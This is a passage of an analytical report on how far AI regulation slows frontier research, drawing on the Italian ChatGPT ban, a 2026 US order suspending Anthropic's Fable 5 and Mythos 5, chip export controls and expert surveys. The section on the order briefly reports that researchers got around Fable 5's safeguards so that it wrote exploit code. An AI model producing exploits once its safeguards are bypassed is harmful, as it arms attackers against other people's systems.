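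Bonabi and colleagues point out that Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at only a few days. That can't fully explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues themselves estimate a 7.9% fall for the first week of the ban, which includes all four of those days. The teams' different measures may explain part of it. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured whether a programmer did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues measured how much. A programmer who made three changes instead of four would affect only the second measure. But this doesn't explain why beginners did better in one study and worse in the other.

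The weekly pattern in *Beyond Code* is also odd, with estimated falls of 7.9%, 2.9%, 0.7% and 7.4% over the four weeks. The loss should have been steady if programmers missed ChatGPT, or declining if they learned to manage without it. Together, the two studies suggest that the ban reduced average output by a few per cent at most, and perhaps not at all.

Some Italians still had access to AI during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden rise in Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide the country a user is in. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology, also remained available. To check whether people had switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. Contributions fell by 5.2% in the first group and 8.5% in the second, a difference small enough to be due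 to chance. Any switching or evasion would make the measured effect smaller than that of a ban nobody could avoid.

### Share prices and financial analysts

The stock market figure is much larger. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares of Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than those of less exposed companies. A summary by WashU, where Bertomeu teaches, gives a similar figure of 8.7% against comparable European shares and reports that newer and smaller companies suffered more.

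The ban's direct cost can't explain a fall that large. A company worth 15 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.6% of its value if it earned nothing for a month. Investors must have feared a much longer ban or stricter rules to come, or something else must have hurt these companies in April 2023. The 9% fall is better evidence of what investors expected than of how much work was lost.

*The impact of generative AI on information processing*, a later paper by the same economists (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues), uses a tighter comparison. It compares financial analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same company, so news about the company affected both groups. During the ban, the analysts in Italy used less AI in their writing and issued fewer earnings forecasts than those abroad.

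These studies all measure what happened to ChatGPT's users, not to OpenAI's research. The programmers weren't building frontier models, and the ChatGPT of 2023 was far less useful to them than today's models would be. Still, the results suggest that technical work can slow when people lose an AI tool. By 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, so if Anthropic's staff had to give up their best model, the company would lose much more than an Italian programmer did in 2023.

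### The order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it was the first model of its class that Anthropic had offered to the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems.

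The government's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an export control order to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, "including foreign national Anthropic employees". American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even within the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer. According to Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), this was apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

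The directive cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic later explained that the cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic obeyed but objected. It tested weaker models and found that several, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. It argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a widely used product, and that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic did want the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

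Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, but the government didn't seem eager to keep the models off the market. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and Fable to return "as soon as possible" (InfoQ, 2026). On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 was still offline at that point (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

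Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government that it would look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026).

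### Did the order slow Anthropic's research?

Customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days. It had been on sale for only three days, so most could return to what they had used the week before, and Anthropic's other models stayed on sale. The suspension therefore affected Anthropic's income much as a 19-day launch delay would have, and such a delay would hardly change its research budget.

The clause on foreign employees is more important, because it applied to people who might have been using the models to build the next ones. Anthropic said it was complying with the directive, but described only what happened to customers in its two statements. It didn't say whether foreign researchers lost access, whether American staff kept theirs, or whether any project stopped. The order could have slowed research, but those statements don't establish whether it did.

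If 40% of the researchers were foreign nationals and each worked 20% more slowly with an older model, Anthropic would have lost 8% of its research labour for the 18 days the order was in force, or about a day and a half of work. Both percentages are invented. But even if all research had stopped for those 18 days, Gan's formula for a complete halt gives a delay of only about six days by the end of his 18-month period.

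The settlement may have taken more from research than the suspension did. Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators, create teams for joint security research, and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. It didn't say how much compute. If research lost only half a percentage point of compute, as in the earlier compliance example, the delay would again be about two days. The staff commitments could slow research more. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic had already doubled the number of people working on its safeguards by moving them from other teams, although no order required that.

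A standing rule of the same kind would disrupt research far more than this one order. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. If every new model required a licence before foreign researchers could use it, a laboratory would lose some of their work with each model, and the delays would add up. It might also struggle to recruit abroad.

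### Why the later release dates don't settle it

Anthropic soon released better models. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. The company's research clearly didn't stop for long, but these dates can't show whether it slowed.

Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 came out 69 days after 5.1. The difference of 15 days is close to the length of the suspension, so the order could have delayed Fable 5.1 by about two weeks. But release dates also depend on when training finishes, how testing goes and what competitors are doing. Anthropic's research was also speeding up during 2026, which could have shortened the second gap. Two gaps are too few to tell whether a difference of 15 days is unusual. The order may instead have delayed research by a few days,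 and Anthropic may have made up the time before September.

Other laboratories make a poor comparison group. OpenAI and Google didn't have to withdraw their models, but they release new ones on different schedules, and the order may have affected them too, by sending them some of Anthropic's customers or by making them spend more time on safeguards for fear of a similar order. The American order also directly affected only one company, once, while the Italian studies could average over tens of thousands of programmers.

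The directive shows that an order prompted by a publicly available product can also cover the people doing research with it, and the Italian order shows that a complaint about training data can close a service without stopping any training. But neither case shows how much a typical suspension slows research. Both ended within a month because the company and the government wanted a settlement, and a longer dispute might have had very different effects.

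Anthropic may have the data for a better test. If its American researchers kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while their foreign colleagues lost them, the order created a natural experiment inside the company. Anthropic could compare how much each group's output changed between early June and the end of the month, as economists compared Italy with its neighbours. With only 18 days of data, the test would probably miss a small effect, but it would measure research directly. The comparison fails if Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, or if American staff ran them for their foreign colleagues.

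## Rules in one country and progress in the rest of the world

The order on Fable 5 bound one American company for 18 days, while its competitors in the United States and China continued their work. Every national rule similarly binds only some of the world's developers. People debating such a rule often conflate three claims: that it slows the country's own developers, that it moves their work abroad, and that it delays the first AGI anywhere in the world.

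Regulation can slow AI laboratories in one region without delaying the first AGI. If the EU slowed every European laboratory by a year, the first AGI would probably still arrive at the same time because, according to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States.

### When a national delay delays the world

Suppose one country leads and would reach AGI in month 0 if it had no rule. A follower would get there $g$ months later. The rule delays the leader by $d$ months. If the follower learns partly by copying the leader, it loses a share $s$ of that time too. If the rule drives researchers or chips to the follower, its arrival comes forward by $m$ months. The delay to the world's first AGI is then

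$$\min(d,\; g + sd - m).$$

The table shows four cases in which the follower starts seven months behind.

| Leader's delay ($d$) | Share passed on ($s$) | Gain from relocation ($m$) | Follower arrives | Delay to the first AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 0 | Month 7 | 3 months |
| 12 months | 0 | 0 | Month 7 | 7 months |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 0 | Month 13 | 12 months |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 4 months | Month 9 | 9 months |

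In the first and third cases, the leader still reaches AGI first, so the rule delays the first AGI by as much as it delays the leader. In the other two, the follower overtakes the leader, and the delay is shorter. If enough work moved abroad, the first AGI could even arrive earlier than it would have without the rule.

A rule that slows only the country that is behind in AI doesn't delay the first AGI. This matters for American controls on chip exports. They are the largest test so far of a rule on AI's inputs, but they aim to slow China, which is behind the United States.

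### Whether the work moves abroad

Some AI work has already moved because of a rule. For years the export controls restricted which chips could enter China, but Chinese companies could generally rent the same chips elsewhere. Researchers could therefore stay in China while their computing moved to places such as Malaysia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to computing power equivalent to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). Computing rented over the internet is one of the two largest sources of that power.

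American laboratories would find it harder to move. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States, and no other country could quickly house that much. Researchers could move more easily, and a rule like the June directive, which covered foreign employees, would give some of them a reason to leave.

Companies' threats to leave are weak evidence that they will. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. OpenAI stayed and later signed the Act's code of practice.

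Governments can also write rules that apply to a company's operations abroad. A US rule of November 2026 does this to Chinese firms, because it depends on where a customer's parent company is headquartered, not where the chips are. Congress could write a similar law covering training by American companies abroad.

### Four years of chip controls

The United States has repeatedly changed its controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describe most of the main changes.

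| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required for exports of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | Stricter limits, covering slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China |
| December 2024 | Controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need |
| January 2025 | A worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the next administration said in May it wouldn't enforce |
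| April 2025 | Licences required for the H20, a later Nvidia chip for China; Washington lifted this in July, but Beijing then restricted imports |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for more powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200 |
| November 2026 | Licences required for chips going to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The January 2026 rule, which followed what Tom's Hardware called a "complete U-turn" by President Trump the month before, seems to have changed little. It came with six conditions, including laboratory reviews and caps on shipments, according to Forkast. TIME reported that Chinese customs officials initially blocked the chips. In July a US official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

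Beijing later issued import licences case by case. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). An H200 has more memory than an H100 but does about as many operations a second, so the two deliveries added less than 1% to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute. Each company's American licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. In November Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China, even though Washington had approved the sales (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

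The newest rule closes off much of Chinese companies' access to rented chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than the processing power of roughly 760 H100s. Data centres already above that level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government considers likely smuggling routes (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

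### How much compute the controls cost China

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute differ mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. It also estimated, from customs records and domestic production, that about 10% of the compute installed since 2022 is in China. ChinaTalk's figure, which includes rented chips, is about an eighth of the world's total.

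The controls have most clearly affected China's own chip production. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricts. If Huawei could use only Chinese memory, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. The controls also keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's manufacturer can.

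Smuggling has replaced some of the missing chips. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of China's total, so smuggling may have increased the country's compute by half. The estimate combines two methods. One starts from public allegations, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false accusations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each seemed to sell.

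The range is wide because investigators may have detected anywhere from 10% to 80% of the smuggling. Trade records offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Controls on chips can still have an effect when smugglers evade them. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and at those prices a laboratory with a fixed budget can buy only half to two-thirds as many.

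### How far behind Chinese models are

By Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results suggested about two months. CAISI's figure is more convincing because the agency chose its tests in advance and included some that weren't public, though it belongs to one of the two competing countries. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, performed about as well as an American one from six months earlier.

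The size of the gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the tests. It seemed to close in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a ranking of text models, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index that gives more than half its weight to agents and short coding tasks. On Epoch AI's broader index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. An early British and American government evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), also found it significantly weaker than the best recent models at cyber tasks.

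Some reports give the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. A small difference in scores can represent many months of work, so these percentages don't show how soon China could take the lead.

Most of the estimates in months also measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese one is now. In the formula above, $g$ should instead be the time China will take to reach America's current level. scaling01 forecast this time for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group in April 2026. Two Chinese companies were on course to match it after about nine months, and the overall Chinese trend pointed to 11 months. These are only forecasts, but they suggest that the lead is longer than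 the usual figures imply. Anthropic's staff had also been using a version of Mythos Preview since February, so a comparison of public releases may miss part of the lead.

### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

Supporters of export controls on advanced chips say the controls slow China's AI progress. Janet Egan, who co-wrote a Center for a New American Security report on Nvidia's H200 chip, told TIME that limited access to advanced chips "has been the primary constraint on China's AI progress". DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip bans, not money. The Council on Foreign Relations argues for keeping the controls on the grounds that Huawei would fall further behind Nvidia even if it made far more chips than most people expect.

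Opponents think the controls have mainly pushed China to replace American technology. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also cites the strain on Japan and the Netherlands, which the first measures pulled into the dispute. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen below 60%, and Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese chipmakers had delivered 1.65 million AI chips. Beijing's willingness to turn away Nvidia's H200 chips suggests it will accept slower AI development now in return for a stronger chip industry later. This also means Washington isn't responsible for all of China's chip shortage.

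Scarce chips have also made Chinese laboratories more efficient. Brookings describes how they made up for having less compute with better algorithms and engineering. One method is quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely. Storing each number in four bits instead of 16 cuts the memory needed by three-quarters. In testimony to Congress, Chan cited Moonshot's use of four-bit numbers, but noted that American companies were developing the same technique. If a published method doubles what each chip can do, a laboratory with more chips gains at least as much from it as one with fewer. Export controls may therefore have sped up American research slightly, by giving Chinese researchers a reason to find such methods.

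China has about a seventh of America's compute but has stayed only months behind. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute would advance at about 38% of the leader's pace. After three years on its own, it would have fallen almost two years further behind. Chinese models haven't fallen that far back, perhaps because Gan's assumption is wrong or because Chinese laboratories use their chips much better. But one would also expect this pattern if they could copy much of what American laboratories had already worked out.

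US chip export controls very probably reduced China's compute. They have probably slowed its AI too, but nobody has measured by how much, and there is no similar country without controls to compare it with. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls were always aimed at advanced AI rather than at chips themselves. By that standard, they should be judged by China's models, where the evidence of an effect is much less clear than it is for compute.

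There is also no good reason to think the chip export controls have delayed the world's first AGI. When Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip that doesn't go to China goes to someone else, quite possibly an American laboratory. Weaker Chinese competition might make American companies feel less hurried, but they are still racing one another.

### The objection that rules hand the lead to China

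President Trump is the most powerful person who holds this view. In September 2026, after several AI executives had called for a slowdown, he replied, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Open Magazine, *AI's Brake War*, 2026). He said the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Vice President JD Vance had warned in Paris in 2025 that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". That year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters said the ban was necessary to beat China, but it didn't become law.

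Companies have made the argument too. Abiri quotes OpenAI's 2025 warning to the US government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and a similar submission from Google. Altman now supports deliberate pacing, which complicates OpenAI's position. Anthropic wants American companies to slow down but also considers a Chinese lead a grave danger. Its paper on AI leadership in 2028 calls for tighter chip controls and for stopping Chinese laboratories from copying American models. In terms of the formula, it wants to raise $g$ so that America can accept a larger $d$.

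This objection is strong against a long pause in one country. If China is nine months behind and works independently, a 12-month American pause would give it the lead and delay the first AGI by only nine months. The objection is much weaker against the laws now in force, which probably delay research by days or weeks. Even the AI Futures Project's moderate waiting rule, with an expected delay of about two months, would leave America ahead. But it would shorten that lead, so American laboratories would have less time to spend on safety later without being overtaken.

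Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one or two years behind America's and putting them to work faster in robots, drones and weapons. If the race depends mainly on putting AI to use, American rules on how people may use AI could matter more than rules on how laboratories train it.

Lawfare questions whether there is a race to win, because AI has no finish line like the Moon landing. That argument is stronger if progress is incremental, since a few months' lead would then matter less. But an AI that could rapidly improve itself might turn a short lead into a large one.

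### The reply that slower American models also slow China

The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because there would be less American work worth copying or stealing. Chinese laboratories can distil American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of better ones. They might also steal American companies' algorithms or models.

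In the formula, $s$ is the size of this effect. If relocation is negligible, the leader stays ahead as long as its delay is shorter than $g/(1-s)$. With a nine-month gap, America could slow down by up to nine months if none of the delay passed to China, and by up to 18 months if half of it did. In *America First*, mtslive points out that the fear of China overtaking America is in tension with other claims, sometimes made by the same people, about where Chinese progress comes from. Anyone who thinks China mostly copies should worry less about an American slowdown, because a follower can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet.

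The reply also depends on the kind of rule. Chinese laboratories can distil a model only if they have access to it, so a 60-day review before public release would keep a new model from them for 60 days while the American company went on using it. This could lengthen the American lead. A pause in American research would shorten the lead at first, because Chinese laboratories could keep learning from the models already on sale.

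Nobody knows how large $s$ is. Anthropic has repeatedly traced attempts at distillation to Chinese laboratories, but scaling01 notes that it is unclear how extensive or useful these attempts were. DeepSeek V4's weaker results on the tests CAISI chose fit the idea that copying improves scores on familiar tasks more than general ability, although DeepSeek may just have published its best results. But Kimi K3 beat every American model at building web pages, which copying alone doesn't easily explain.

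Two comparisons could provide better evidence. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public, so researchers could check whether Chinese laboratories took longer to match it than to match publicly available models. When an American company blocks accounts it suspects of distillation, researchers could also compare the later progress of the blocked laboratories with that of the others. If the blocked laboratories' progress slows sharply, $s$ is large. If Chinese laboratories keep up, or regularly make advances that American ones then copy, $s$ is small and the objection is stronger.

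The November rule on rented chips is a similar test of how much compute matters. From February, Chinese companies that rely on foreign data centres may lose much of their compute, while those with their own chips in China keep theirs. If the companies that rely on foreign data centres don't fall behind, chips probably matter less than supporters of the controls believe.

### China's own rules

China also regulates AI. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research on systems that aren't available to that public. At first, the rules affected when companies could release their products. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only at the end of August, after the government approved it. Approvals later became routine, and by the end of 2024 the internet regulator had registered 302 generative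 AI services. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of American ones despite China's rules on chatbots, though the gap might have been smaller without those rules. Rules that don't restrict research should have little effect on its pace. Beijing's limits on imported chips affect research more directly, and may well have slowed it more than all its rules on chatbots.

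In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on AI technology. These would restrict what leaves the country but not what its laboratories do, so they should have little direct effect on the pace of Chinese research.

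## What researchers, companies and forecasters expect

Nobody has measured how much most rules slow frontier research, and expert opinion is a limited substitute. Several organisations have surveyed AI researchers, managers and forecasters, but they have mostly asked when AGI will arrive or how fast AI should advance, and hardly ever how much a particular law would change either.

### The pace researchers prefer

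*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, contacted about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. It offered each person $50, and 2,778 responded, 15% of those it could reach.

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), each respondent saw only some of the questions, and 675 answered one about how fast AI would have to advance worldwide in the following five years for them to feel "most optimistic for humanity's future". Of these, 34.7% preferred slower progress, 26.9% the current speed and 38.4% faster progress. With so few respondents, the 3.7-point lead for faster over slower progress could easily be due to chance. The gap was wider among those with strong preferences, as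 15.6% chose "much faster" and 4.8% "much slower".

Respondents had to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally". That removes the fear of being overtaken, so the answers are relevant to a rule that binds every laboratory in the world. Someone who chose "somewhat slower" might still oppose a law that slowed only American companies. The answers also don't show whether respondents expected regulation to slow progress, because a person can want slower progress and doubt that any law would achieve it.

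Many respondents wanted more safety work without a slowdown. In a separate question with 1,329 answers, 70% said society should give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022. If 70% want more priority for safety research and 65% don't want slower progress, at least 35% must hold both views. These respondents might support a law that made laboratories do more safety research, but not one that limited how fast they could develop AI.

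The survey probably under-represents the people whom a development rule would affect most. Grace and colleagues compared samples of people who did and didn't respond, and found that industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The survey doesn't seem to have attracted mainly people with strong views about AGI, since only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when it would arrive. But that low share may also mean that few respondents had expertise on the question.

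These answers are also three years old. They predate the EU AI Act and SB 53, and "current speed" meant the speed of 2023. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. In July 2025, Katja Grace wrote that the results "should be out soon", replying to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), but AI Impacts doesn't seem to have published them since.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees disagreed about how to govern it, and some thought certain remedies might be worse than the problem. Researchers at frontier laboratories took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. Laboratory staff see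 unreleased models, which should make them better informed, but their careers, and often their shares, depend on AI advancing quickly.

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* covers a 2025 study led by the president of AAAI, a scientific society for AI. If the sceptics are right, a rule that slowed only language models might not delay AGI much. It could still delay it indirectly, because language models bring in much of the money for AI research and now do some of the research.

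### Which inputs researchers think matter

AI Impacts also asked respondents how AI progress over the previous decade would have differed with only half as much of one of five inputs: researchers' effort, the fall in computing costs, work on training data, funding, or progress in algorithms. They thought halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI the most, and halving researchers' effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least, according to the preprint of the same paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

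This doesn't necessarily mean that limits on chips would slow research more than limits on staff, because the question about computing was different from the others. It asked about costs falling half as far on a logarithmic scale, a wording that AI Impacts kept to match its earlier surveys. If computing became 100 times cheaper over the decade, half as far on that scale would be 10 times cheaper, so a dollar would buy a tenth as much computing as it really did. Respondents would then be comparing a tenfold loss of computing with a twofold loss of researchers, and it would be surprising if they didn't think the loss of computing was worse.

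Respondents may also have misunderstood the question, since unusually many answered that halving an input would have made no difference or would have prevented all progress.

The results are better evidence against the idea that only compute matters. Respondents thought all five inputs had contributed substantially, so a rule that halved any of them for ten years would probably have slowed AI. No law now in force comes close to doing that. The answers also describe a decade in which people did the research. AI now does some of it, so a limit on chips also limits a laboratory's research labour.

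### What the forecast dates assume

The best-known result of the 2023 survey is a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2061 in the 2016 survey. These dates are weak evidence about the effect of regulation, because respondents had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". A law that stopped most AI research could reasonably count as such a disruption. Respondents were also told to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption, so a rule that kept AI out of hospitals shouldn't have affected their answers.

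Another 774 respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation, without being told to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Their date was 2116. Grace and colleagues mention disruption as one possible explanation for the 69-year difference. But this group had also just considered several specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. The difference therefore shouldn't be treated as the delay they expected from wars, laws and other disruptions.

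Even a small change in wording doubled respondents' estimate of how long it would take for human-level AI to have a 50% chance of existing. The estimate was 17 years when they were asked to name the year, and 34 years when they were asked for the probability by certain years.

The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent forecasts from a panel it surveys repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results for April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters'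 was 2047.

Under the institute's definition, AGI must be commercially available and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If a laboratory built a system this capable in 2035 and used it for its own research, but a release rule prevented it from selling the system until 2037, AGI would arrive in 2037 by this definition. Without the requirement that the system be on sale, it would arrive in 2035. People who agree about everything a law would do could therefore still disagree about whether it would delay AGI.

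The institute also asked its panel what would enable or block AGI by 2040, which is closer to a question about regulation, but its summary of the results doesn't include the answers.

Forecasts also depend on who makes them. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey by the website AI Digest in which the median date for human-level AI was 2030, two decades earlier than the expert panel's. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the respondents were mostly junior AI professionals who already expected AGI soon.

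*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that neither group has a record of predicting AGI, but their shorter-term forecasts can be checked. On a hard programming benchmark, the panel's median expert expected the best score to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's questions soon after the survey closed. AI Digest's respondents were about right on benchmarks in 2025 but underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow.

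If changing a question's wording can move a forecast by 17 years, and asking a different group can move it by 20, comparing surveys from before and after a law can't reveal a delay of a few days or months. To detect one, researchers would have to ask the same people when they expect AGI with and without the law.

### Forecasts with and without restraint

The nearest published example seems to be a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, about when AGI would arrive if three AI laboratories constrained their capabilities before 2026, and when if they didn't. The combined forecast of 15 people was 16 May 2030 with restraint and 15 April 2028 without it, a difference of 25 months. The question was about restraint by laboratories rather than a law, although a law could require similar restraint.

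These forecasters did not necessarily expect restraint to delay AGI by 25 months. Laboratories might be more likely to hold back if AGI was far away anyway, perhaps because they had less to lose. For example, a forecaster might think AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2032, and that restraint makes no difference to the date. She might also think laboratories have a 25% chance of holding back if AGI is due in 2028 and a 75% chance if it is due in 2032.

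If she learns that laboratories held back, the later date becomes three times as likely as the earlier one, and her average forecast is 2031. If she learns that they didn't, her average forecast is 2029. The two forecasts differ by two years even though she thinks restraint has no effect. The bias could also go the other way. If laboratories held back because their models were improving alarmingly fast, the difference between the forecasts would understate the delay.

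Metaculus annulled the half of the question that assumed restraint because three laboratories didn't constrain their capabilities in time, so that forecast can't be checked. The forecast without restraint can still turn out right or wrong, but it won't show on its own what restraint would have done.

It would be better to ask forecasters about a bill that was about as likely to pass as to fail. They could give one date for AGI if the bill passed by a single vote and another if it failed by a single vote. A result that close would provide little evidence about how fast AI was advancing, so the difference between the dates would mostly reflect what forecasters expected the law to do. They would still need to know exactly what the bill required, since a reporting duty and a waiting period before internal use could have very different effects.

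In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop at which professional forecasters and AI experts considered policies for reducing AI's risks. The institute had organised that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause. Some questions concerned how likely a development such as recursive self-improvement was with and without a given policy. These are more relevant to regulation than most AGI forecasts, but they have the same problem, because a government that adopts a strict policy may be reacting to signs that the development is near.

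Ordinary forecasts of AGI already allow for the chance of new rules, but this usually shifts the forecast too little to notice. Metaculus users gave a 5% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030. If such a treaty would delay AGI by ten years, a 5% chance adds only six months to the average forecast. A forecaster could therefore believe that strict rules would delay AGI substantially and still predict that it will arrive soon, because she doubts that governments will adopt those rules.

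Some forecasters expect regulation to matter more after AGI exists. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* calls regulation "a very strong argument" for expecting a long gap between AGI and its spread through the economy. Regulation could delay adoption in this way and still have almost no effect on when AGI arrives.

### What companies expect from the AI Act

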